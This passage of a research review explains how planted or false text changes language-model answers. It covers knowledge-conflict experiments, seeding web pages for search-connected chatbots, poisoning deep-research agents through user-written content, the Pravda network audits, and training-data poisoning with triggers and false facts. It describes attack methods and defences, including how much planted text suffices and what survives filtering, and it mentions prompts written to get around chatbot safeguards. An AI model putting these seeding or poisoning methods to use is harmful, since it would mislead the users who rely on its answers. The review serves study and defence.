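This is consistent with the idea that familiar facts are harder for the prompt to override, though the effect is modest. The measures register any change in probability, whether or not the model's answer ends up matching the text. For open questions, texts that the model's answer matched had significantly higher persuasion scores than those it didn't match for only 59% of the relations. Because Du and colleagues counted appearances with the *correct* answer, their experiment doesn't show whether a wrong answer that frequently appears with the subject, such as B, is equally hard to override.

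Sentences saying that something was *not* the answer often moved the probabilities by a different amount than sentences saying that it was, sometimes more and sometimes less. A page that denies a rumour of B's victory therefore has no predictable effect in these models.

### What newer models do with a false sentence

Pythia and T5 differ greatly from the chatbots of 2026, which developers train extensively to follow instructions and use supplied text. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 PopQA questions, divided into thirds by the popularity of the subject. Each question came with one false sentence, which might name David Nutter as the director of *Supercock*, a film Gus Trikonis directed.

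The model either saw the sentence before it answered, or answered first and then read that a new source contradicted its answer. On 100 of the questions, another prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The last four columns show how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Right with no document | Sentence first, famous subjects | Model answered first, obscure subjects | Model answered first, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
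|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the sentence came first, four of the five models followed it almost every time, even for famous subjects. Longpre and colleagues found that larger models rely more on memory, but this evidently did not hold for these much larger models. Training to follow instructions is a likely reason, though the comparison can't establish it.

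Once a model had stated an answer, the subject's popularity affected how often it abandoned that answer. Claude and GPT-5.5 did so about 95% of the time for obscure subjects and 71–72% of the time for famous ones. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts, but its results show this is the rate for obscure ones.) This could matter in an ordinary conversation where a chatbot names B from memory, the user asks it to check, and the search returns the match report.

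Lack of knowledge only partly explains why the models accepted the false sentence. They named the right director unaided on only 40–62% of the questions, but they also gave up many correct answers. When the prompt quoted the model's earlier answer before giving the false sentence, Claude switched on 93% of the questions it had answered correctly, and GPT-5.5 on 98%. Llama's switching depended more on whether its earlier answer was right. It switched on 57% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones.

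The final column suggests that the three proprietary models, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, could still recall the facts they had learned and usually followed the sentence because the prompt seemed to call for it. Someone who writes a statement and then asks about it may well want an answer based on it. The rates in that column are uncertain because the paper's breakdown by popularity gives different averages, about 6% for Gemini and 41% for Llama. The overall rates may leave out answers that matched neither name.

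These were also single sentences with no named source. A model might treat a long web page differently, and Jeripity Venkata warns that results from artificial conflicts don't reliably carry over to real retrieval.

### Following a false fact without adopting it

In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger studied what happens after a model goes along with a false fact in its prompt. They wanted to train a single model to treat any fact between special tags as its own knowledge, so that safety researchers would not have to train a new model for each false belief they studied. The untrained version of their main model, Qwen3-8B, is a useful baseline.

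In one test, that version acted on the tagged fact in about 30% of its responses, but in only 8% did it do so without mentioning where the fact came from. When the researchers asked whether the fact was accurate, then twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted it, the model still maintained the falsehood in only 0.6% of conversations, or about two in 320.

Differences between the two studies may explain why this result seems to contradict Jeripity Venkata's rates of over 90%. Asking a model to judge a statement prompts it to compare the statement with its memory, while asking a question after the statement does not. Many of Sutradhar and Roger's facts were also absurd, such as New York being the capital of Canada and lying in the Himalayas, and Qwen3-8B is much smaller than the models in Jeripity Venkata's study.

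The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 1,000 false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tags before each document. Afterwards, the model maintained new tagged facts in 47% of the challenging conversations. This rose to 55% after further training that rewarded it for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, but that reward may have taught the model to hide the source rather than accept the fact. Training on more facts strengthened the effect, but a larger, 27-billion-parameter model still mostly named the prompt as its source.

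The experiment gives the model facts in tags rather than web pages, so it doesn't test ordinary search. But its baseline suggests that retrieved text can determine an answer without changing what the model would say from memory. A sceptical follow-up question may then make the model return to the answer it remembers, which could correct an error taken from a false page or replace a correct answer with a misremembered one.

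### When the retrieved pages disagree with each other

A search usually returns several pages, and they may make different claims. Earlier work cited by Jeripity Venkata found that models tend to favour the page that agrees with their memory. To see what else affects this choice, *Whose Facts Win?* used only invented people, places and events, so the models had no memory of them to rely on.

The researchers gave 13 open models two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and made them choose between the two versions. They measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they attributed the tables to different sources. The models generally trusted governments most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, so a model's answer can depend on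 the popularity of the source as well as the popularity of a name.

Repetition overturned this ranking. The researchers set one table from a government body against the following:

- Two identical tables from two different social media users. All 13 models switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 33.9 percentage points.
- Two identical tables from the *same* user. All 13 switched again, with an average shift of 30.0 points, although nobody new had confirmed the claim.
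- One table with both users named above it. The models stayed with the government, and the average shift was 6.2 points.

A single table naming two sources had less effect than two separate tables, because the models responded to how many times the text appeared, not how many sources it named. Telling the models to consider the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it cut the effect of repeating an unattributed table in Gemma 3 4B from 45.9 points to 9.6.

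Deleting duplicates would solve the problem in this experiment, but web pages often repeat a claim in different words. It can be hard to tell whether ten newspapers each checked a result or all copied one agency's story. The forced choice may exaggerate the effect, although eight of the 13 models gave an added "Can't be answered" option a probability below 10% when no sources were named. None of the models could reason before choosing, and they are smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026.

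There is less evidence on newer models. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on contradictions in stored information about a user. The models were better at describing a contradiction than at expressing suitable doubt or asking the question that would resolve it. Personal preferences differ from sports results, but this gap resembles the one Wu and colleagues found when models noticed that a request was impossible and complied anyway.

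### Five pages about the final

Suppose a user asks who won the tournament, and the search returns five pages that all mention B: three previews that name B as the favourite, a biography of B, and a match report saying that A won. Only the match report gives the result.

| Answer | What would lead to it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | The match report reaches the prompt before the model has answered | Four of Jeripity Venkata's five models followed a single sentence at least 94% of the time; Hu and colleagues' models made almost no errors with profiles |
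| B | The system skips the search because the tournament is famous | Mallen and colleagues' rule would do this |
| B | The system passes on only the top few pages, and the previews outrank the report | Fayyaz and colleagues' retrievers often preferred pages without the answer; such paragraphs halved GPT-3's accuracy |
| B | The model has already named B | Claude and GPT-5.5 kept their own answer, or gave some other response, for over a quarter of famous subjects |
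| B | Two of the pages wrongly state that B won | Repeated claims beat a more credible source in *Whose Facts Win?* |
| "I can't tell" | The report is missing, or the model notices a contradiction | GPT-4o sometimes replied that the document lacked the information |

A current model with all five pages in its prompt will most likely answer A. The previews only predicted that B would win, so they don't contradict the match report. The repetition experiment doesn't directly apply, because its tables repeated an explicit claim, while the previews repeat only a name.

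The biography may be more likely to mislead the model. If it lists earlier years in which B won the same tournament, it could cause the knowledge overshadowing that Zhang and colleagues described, but through the prompt instead of the training text. Jeripity Venkata's single sentences could not cause this because they contained nothing else that the model could confuse with the answer.

None of these experiments tests whether mentions of B alone can outweigh a clear statement that A won. Researchers could test this by keeping the match report in the prompt and adding zero to 20 previews about B, then repeating the test with equally long previews about players who did not reach the final. If errors increased only with the previews about B, repeating a name would be enough to mislead the model. If errors increased equally with both, it would be more likely that the model was missing the result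 because the prompt was long.

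## Publishing pages for search-connected models to find

In the experiments on knowledge conflicts, researchers chose the text that the models read. On the open web, anybody can publish a page, and a search engine may pass it to a chatbot. Publishing text to change what models answer is called *seeding*. In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, very little text was sometimes enough. If seeding worked mainly through repetition, somebody who wanted chatbots to name the losing finalist would have to publish a great deal.

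### One page about hot dogs

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, spent 20 minutes writing a false article for his personal website. It ranked technology journalists as hot dog eaters and put Germain first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. The other names were imaginary people and real reporters who had agreed to appear. Within a day, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

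Germain gave more detail in a radio interview, On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* At first the chatbots sometimes said that the article might be a joke. Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, which seemed to stop these remarks. The false answers lasted for weeks. Germain has not said how many times he asked or what share of the answers repeated the story, so we know that one page can be enough to produce false answers, but not how often it does. It is unclear why Claude did better. It may have recognised the joke, or its search may not have returned the page.

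The trick did not need repetition, because nobody else had written about the subject. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* pointed out that Google's figures for searches on the topic were a flat line. Such a topic is called a *data void*, meaning that it has so few reliable pages that a small number of pages can determine what a search returns. In the finalist example, mentions of B compete with reports that A won, but here there were no competing reports. The models also reported the relation just as the page stated it, so this was not a co-occurrence error. Most of Jeripity Venkata's models followed a single false sentence even about famous films, so chatbots unsurprisingly followed a whole article that nothing contradicted.

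In the 2000s, pranksters made George W. Bush's biography a top Google result for "miserable failure" by linking to it with those words from many websites (Fortune, 2024). A single page on an obscure personal site would have had little effect on the ranking. Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to stop such pranks.

A made-up claim seemed less likely to be repeated when it had competition. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a page claiming victory in a different hot-dog contest, but a chatbot still named Germain as champion. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guessed that the story's spread had helped, since the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated the claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If so, this resembles the denied rumour in the finalist example. But the BBC is also a far more prominent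 site than either reporter's page, and Germain could not remember which chatbot Notopoulos had tested.

### What Google changed

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. They also objected that nobody asks who the best hot-dog-eating technology journalist is. Germain replied with examples from questions that people do ask. He had found AI answers that repeated a supplement company's dismissal of health concerns, and a hair transplant clinic in Turkey that had apparently got Google to recommend it.

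Google's answer about hot dogs changed shortly after Germain contacted the company. When On Point's presenter tried the question live on 27 May, Google called the idea a deliberate internet hoax and cited Germain. The correction may have applied only to that answer. Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When Scientific American's interviewer searched for it after the BBC story came out, AI Overviews still described the fictional officers as real.

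On 15 May 2026, Google changed the opening of its spam policies to count "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google described the change as a clarification, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, confirms that the change added no new rules. Germain found another site using the same trick that day. The policy lets Google remove such a page once it finds one, but a page that lasts only a few weeks can still mislead people.

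### Thirteen words on a page that many searches return

Data voids are common for odd questions, but sellers want to appear in answers to popular ones. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied questions such as how to cancel a Comcast contract or where to eat Mexican food near Austin. (This Zhang is not one of those who studied overshadowing and artificial countries.) A deep-research agent splits a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations.

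The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google's search results, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where users supply the content, and more than half of these were from Reddit. The systems repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions that compared products.

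A person who adds a sentence to such a page could therefore reach many users without knowing exactly what they will ask. To test this without putting false claims online, the researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent. Whenever a chosen page appeared, their software added about 13 words promoting a fictional product or business to the page's search snippet, which was usually about 25 words long. These are the results when they altered one page per topic:

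| System | Runs that retrieved the page | Reports that cited the page | Reports that named the fictional entity | Reports that named it, if the run retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The fourth column is the product of the first and the last percentages. For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307. No report named the fictional entity unless the search had returned the altered page.

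The paper's summary gives 38–51% as the share of reports that *cited* the planted text. According to the detailed results, this is the share that *named* the fictional entity among runs that retrieved the page. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the entity and 34–61% cited the page.

These results are hard to explain by how often a name appears, because the planted words made up only 0.1–3.1% of the text that the searches returned. In another test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic. The addition made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, yet 30–53% of the reports that could have used it named the entity. In this attack, the same page recurs across many different searches, though the name itself can be rare.

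Getting a model to name a planted entity is also easier than getting it to replace a right answer. In the Austin example, Co-STORM's report added the fictional Sol Azteca to a list of real restaurants, which could take another entry without contradicting the rest. A question about who won a final has only one right answer, so the model would have to accept a planted claim over the match report. The experiment did not test this kind of replacement.

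Results varied widely by topic. When a run retrieved the altered page, 45–100% of reports named a fictional roadside assistance service, depending on the system, but only 0–30% named a fictional cryptocurrency. The researchers suggest that the model treated an unknown cryptocurrency as less trustworthy. For two topics on common supplements, searches almost never returned the altered page because few user-written pages appeared repeatedly in the results, which health authorities' websites may dominate.

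A later test used questions about more obscure supplements, for which there was little or no authoritative evidence. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 of 460 questions and recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 reports, or 10%. This fits the idea that planted text is more effective where reliable pages are scarce, although the questions for the two tests were selected differently.

### How far the results extend

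The study has several weak points. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when OpenAI released it in 2024, and a leading model of late 2026 might be less likely to accept the planted claims. The researchers chose the target pages using each system's own search records, which an outsider would not have. They also wrote the planted text after seeing 80% of each topic's questions. The snippet test depends on the search engine displaying the planted words, but it might show another part of the page. The test with full threads avoids this problem.

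The figures for single topics are also unreliable. In the main results for Comcast, Co-STORM named the fictional entity in 41% of the runs that retrieved the page. In a separate test of text length, with the same topic and number of words, it did so in 72%. Those percentages would fit 7 of 17 runs and 13 of 18, so a few runs can change the percentage a lot.

Testing commercial systems would have required publishing false text where real users could find it, which the researchers considered unethical, so they only counted the sources those systems cited. Sites with user-written content supplied 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 (0.4%) in OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's product may therefore be much less exposed, though a system can also use pages that it doesn't cite.

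### Defences that failed or cost something

Dropping all pages from eight user-content sites stops this attack on those sites. It also reduced the number of pages Co-STORM read per question from 12.5 to 10.2. The paper's summary says that this degrades the reports, but the measured loss was tiny: an automated grader's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how much the sources differed fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers argue that these measures largely miss what such sites contribute, such as first-hand accounts of cancelling a contract. That is plausible, but then the effect of blocking on the reports is still mostly unmeasured. Blocking these sites also doesn't exclude pages on personal websites, such as Germain's.

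Filters that look for unnatural text did poorly, scoring 0.62–0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even those scores are misleading, because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts. A filter that removed odd-looking text would discard real users' comments and keep the advertisement. Having a language model check every user-written snippet would add 7–11% to the number of model calls. The researchers calculated this increase but did not measure how many planted snippets the check would catch.

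The researchers also compared the altered reports with clean reports on the same question. Similarity scores were 0.86–0.89, compared with 0.72–0.80 for clean reports on different questions within a topic. They conclude that checking finished reports doesn't work. The comparison is a weak test, since two reports on the same question would be more alike than reports on different ones anyway. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. But the conclusion is probably right, because adding one restaurant to a list changes very little of the text.

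### Where marketers draw the line

Companies already pay for this kind of visibility. The trade calls it generative engine optimisation or AI-engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation. Germain cited a study of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product of some kind, which found that about 44% of them linked to a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes firms that advertise brand placements on Reddit expressly to change AI answers. The moderators of one Reddit forum on self-experimentation banned discussion of peptides because they could not keep up with disguised promotion.

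Marketing publications mostly follow Google's spam rules in distinguishing optimisation from manipulation. PPC Land lists hidden text, mass-produced pages and inauthentic mentions among the practices the rules forbid. SEO Sherpa, an agency that sells search optimisation, presents the May update as a blow to less scrupulous competitors in *Google Just Closed the AI Search Loophole That Gurus Have Been Selling*. By this standard, a company may write a clear and accurate page about its product hoping that a chatbot will use it, but may not fabricate customer praise.

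Whether a page counts as manipulation often depends on who wrote it and why. Google defines mass-produced spam by its primary purpose, which is to manipulate rankings without helping users, but neither a search engine nor a model can determine that purpose from the page. A company that ranks itself first may sincerely believe it is the best. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that moderators face the same problem, because a planted restaurant tip looks just like a real customer's. Zhang and Triedman think Reddit and Wikipedia should not have to solve the problem alone. Reddit replied that it has spent 20 years detecting manipulated content, and that promotion aimed at chatbots can backfire when users notice it.

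Zhang also said that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same, but *Whose Facts Win?* found that models prefer governments to social media users when the two disagree. Both could be true, because no government page in the Cornell experiment denied that Sol Azteca existed.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, is the case that looks most like an attempt to exploit frequency. The sites republish material from Russian state media and other sources in dozens of languages, and they put out roughly 3.6 million articles in 2024. They have very few readers. One of the English-language sites, for example, had about 955 visitors a month. The low readership led researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, to suspect that the network was publishing for AI models, a tactic they called "LLM grooming".

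NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard is a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims to AI developers. A month later, researchers ran a similar audit and found a rate of 5%. They published it in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* The two audits compare as follows:

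| | March 2025 audit (NewsGuard) | April 2025 audit (Misinformation Review) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten, with no separate results for each | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malign version | 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure details from Pravda stories |
| Responses | 450 | 416, with each prompt used 32 times |
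| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.55% (151) | 5% (21) |
| Linked to a Pravda page | 12% (56) | 8% (34) |

The audits differ much less on how often chatbots linked to the network than on how often they repeated its claims. The repetition rates differ partly because NewsGuard counted an answer that repeated a claim as misinformation even if it included a warning to be cautious, whereas the April audit counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

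The prompts also differed. A third of NewsGuard's, 150 in all, were malign, meaning that they asked for misinformation and sometimes included instructions meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards. These could account for most of the 151 repetitions but evidently not all, because four of the ten chatbots also repeated a false story when asked simply whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. NewsGuard's report doesn't break down its results by type of prompt, so readers cannot tell how often an ordinary question produced a false answer.

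NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts by arguing that real users include propagandists and people with an agenda. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but not to combine their results with those from neutral prompts in a single figure. NewsGuard also points out that later tests will find fewer errors because fact-checks are published in the meantime. This could well have affected the April audit, since NewsGuard had itself published corrections of some of the claims seven weeks earlier. In an informal retest in November 2025, described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the stories NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

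The April audit's 416 responses came from only 13 prompts, so the 5% could change considerably with different prompts. Three of the prompts were about claims that reputable media had widely debunked, which makes errors less likely.

### Deliberate seeding or a data void?

The April audit attributes the links to data voids and finds little support for grooming. Of its 416 responses, 34 linked to Pravda, all of them answers to narrow prompts, either NewsGuard's or those about obscure details. None of the 96 responses to the three prompts on widely debunked claims linked to Pravda, though about eight would have if links were equally likely for every prompt.

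Copilot produced nearly all the links to Pravda, but Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Only four responses linked to Pravda to support such a claim. Similarly, at least 95 of the 151 false answers NewsGuard recorded contained no link to the network, although two of the ten chatbots it tested never cite sources. Chatbots may therefore have picked up many of the claims elsewhere, perhaps from the media that Pravda copies.

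Sadeghi (2025), NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, accepts much of this in *AI and Data Voids*. Nearly all the chatbots that NewsGuard tested answered correctly about the well-documented massacre in Bucha. They did worse when asked about a Danish pilot supposedly killed in Ukraine, who did not exist and whose name had hardly appeared online before. Sadeghi also describes tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in languages with little reliable coverage, such as Gaelic and Finnish. But Sadeghi blames repetition as well. By May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the claims, citing other Russian propaganda sites instead. Sadeghi concludes that once a falsehood has spread through dozens of sites, AI will almost inevitably repeat it.

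The two explanations are compatible, since a data void is a shortage of other pages and seeding is an attempt to fill it. According to the April audit, successful grooming would produce Pravda links across all kinds of prompts. But planted pages should work best where they have little competition, so successful seeding through search would also explain finding them only in answers to narrow questions. The finding does count against the stronger claim that the network has distorted chatbots' answers generally.

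Neither audit tested whether the *number* of articles matters. Three million pages could help in at least two ways. They cover more obscure topics, which raises the chance that one of them matches an unusual question. They may also put several copies of a claim into the same prompt, which was enough to sway the models in *Whose Facts Win?* Only the second would be an effect of repetition on the model's choice. (Whether the articles also affect what models learn in training is a separate question, which audits of chatbots with search cannot answer.)

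Publishing many pages can also lead better-known sites to link to them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used Pravda pages as sources. When a claim from a site with a few hundred readers appears in a Wikipedia article, it is on the kind of page that the Cornell researchers found agents retrieved repeatedly.

### Later audits

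Later audits looked at other Russian sources, so they can't show whether the Pravda network's influence has grown. In October 2025, ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, reported that of the chatbots it tested, ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources and was the most affected by biased wording in questions, while Gemini often displayed safety warnings. Questions about peace talks produced twice as many citations of state-attributed sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees.

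*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes an audit of five models that the British think tank Demos published in July 2026. Demos researchers took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. They wrote prompts in English, German and French. About 52% of the responses rejected or debunked the claims in some way, and 16.6% endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

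OpenAI replied that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 mini, a retired model that was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished the bare model in the test from its finished product. These are fair objections to using the percentages as estimates of what ordinary users see. Google and xAI did not respond before publication. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company has a team that works to detect foreign influence operations.

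Carl Miller, who helped found the Demos unit behind the research, blames technical details that make the foundation's pages easy to find and make them look legitimate. The claims were lurid; one was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. Reliable outlets have little reason to cover such a story until it is widely known, so a search for it may return mainly pages that promote it.

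## Publishing text to change what models learn in training

When a search engine drops a planted page, chatbots that rely on it stop finding the page. Text that gets into a model's training data could have a longer effect, because it could change what the model answers with search turned off. *Data poisoning* means adding text to training data to change how a model behaves.

Several experiments show that a model can learn a false statement from planted text that asserts it. Planted text could also mislead a model merely by mentioning the wrong name alongside the subject, without stating anything false, but nobody seems to have tested that directly. None of the studies below documents a case of someone doing either of these things to a model the public uses.

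### A few hundred documents and a trigger

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten popular datasets and showed that an outsider could get altered content into the data that developers train on. The content of many of these datasets could change before a developer downloaded it. The researchers knew of no real attack at the time. They supplied software that lets users check whether the content has changed.

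It was still unclear how much text an attacker would need. Earlier researchers had expressed the amount as a percentage, which makes large models look safe, since 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage or the number of documents matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more ordinary text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular string of characters, called a *trigger*.

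The trigger did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training text.

The researchers planted a response to a trigger rather than a false belief about the world. Ordinary text presumably never contains the trigger, so the model learns no other response to it from that text, and adding more changes little. A false claim about who owns Bell Labs would have to compete with every document that names the real owner, and a larger collection contains more of those documents. The trigger is closer to Germain's hot dog ranking, which succeeded because nobody else had written about the subject.

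Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test whether the trigger survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, a trigger that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The researchers also leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more documents.

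### Teaching a model false statements

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, the collection from which Kang and Choi took their counts. They replaced 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors. They still did as well on the usual medical benchmarks as models trained on the original text, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would not have noticed the problem.

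The researchers then checked the models' output against a database of known medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The check's F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 85.7%, so about one warning in five was a false alarm. Their main result is about medical errors in general, so it doesn't show how much text it takes to reverse one particular fact.

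In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues (not the team that studied overshadowing) planted specific claims in training data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from invented conversations. These conversations favoured one product over another in 50 comparisons and gave the wrong answer to 50 factual questions, such as whether Texas is larger than California. After chatbot training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers. The largest model replied that Texas was slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states.

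That experiment planted 100 million tokens of text, or about a million per comparison if divided evenly. Slocum and colleagues needed a similar amount, one to five million tokens, to make their finetuned model adopt a false claim. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with a gibberish trigger, which still worked at 0.001%.

Neither study varied how much true text competed with the false text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, did so with four Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They continued training on passages about a small set of well-established facts, such as the capital of France, and changed the share of passages that gave a plausible wrong answer:

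| Share of passages that were false | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract attributes the figure of over 55% to "moderate" poisoning of 50–100%, but the detailed results show that reaching it took 90% poisoning. When true and false passages were equally common, about 40% of the answers matched the true version, about 30% matched the false one and about 30% matched neither. The true version probably had an advantage because of what the models had learned earlier.

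In one experiment, concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted more than specialised ones, which goes against the idea that rare facts are the easiest to overturn. But even the specialised facts came from subjects such as chemistry and appeared in many reference works, so none were as obscure as Tim Mitchell's birthplace. The training text was also all about the tested facts, a concentration that nobody could achieve by publishing web pages.

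A model can learn a claim from much less text when nothing contradicts it. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) wanted to give copyright holders a way to detect whether a developer had trained on their documents. They invented a dish called Heritage Pie, supposedly from Argentina, and added passages about it to the training text of a model with 160 million parameters. With 256 passages, less than 0.1% of the text, the model gave the planted details a significantly higher probability than random alternatives, such as France as the country of origin.

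The effect weakened when Cui and colleagues increased the training text from 100 million to a billion tokens. This seems to conflict with the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found, but the two experiments differed in scaling and in what they measured. Cui and colleagues kept the model small while adding text, whereas most of the comparisons in the trigger study enlarged both together, and larger models can learn from fewer examples. A preference for Argentina can also shrink gradually without disappearing, while Souly and colleagues mainly checked whether the output had clearly turned to gibberish.

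### What survives filtering and later training

Before training on web pages, developers extract the main text, discard pages that seem low-quality and remove duplicates. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would survive these steps, using reader comments as their example. They inserted text into copies of crawled pages, without posting anything on real sites, and processed the copies with the public tools used for OLMo's training data.

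Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments on those pages, and 5.5% of these then passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page would end up in the training text:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

On pages with comments, the last two factors give about 4%. Getting a few hundred documents into the training text this way would therefore require planting far more than a few hundred on the web. The researchers note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same collection. But this comparison overstates how much a model could learn from the comments, because the average planted comment had under 40 words, while a Wikipedia document is a whole article.

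The filters did little to block planted comments in particular. They judge whole pages, and pages with ordinary comments passed only slightly more often (7.2%) than pages with planted ones. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Having a language model rewrite the training text, as some developers do, removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. Cui and colleagues' passages about Heritage Pie also got through several deduplication filters, because each was worded differently. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text of a page.

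Later training was a bigger obstacle. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of tokens, the highest dose, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Those percentages are based on only 60 comparisons, so the remaining difference is one or two comparisons. In the smallest model, about 40% of the effect remained after instruction tuning.

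This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 experiment, in which planted preferences survived chatbot training. The results may differ because the two teams used different data for the later training and made different comparisons. The evidence doesn't yet show whether a planted preference would survive in a finished chatbot.

False facts may be more durable when later text never mentions the subject. Tian and Rizoiu taught a model false capitals and then continued training it on text that left those countries out. Its false answers rose from 121 to 146 of 165 prompts. Training on true statements restored the right answers but did not always repair decisions that depended on them. In one version of the experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones. After correction, these models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but in a guessing game that depended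 on the capitals, they led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, when chance was 12.5%. Models without the false training scored 88.4% after the same correction.

When the researchers added the false statements but kept the true ones, the corrected models still scored 82.7%. This is closer to what someone could do on the web, where publishing false statements doesn't remove the true ones.

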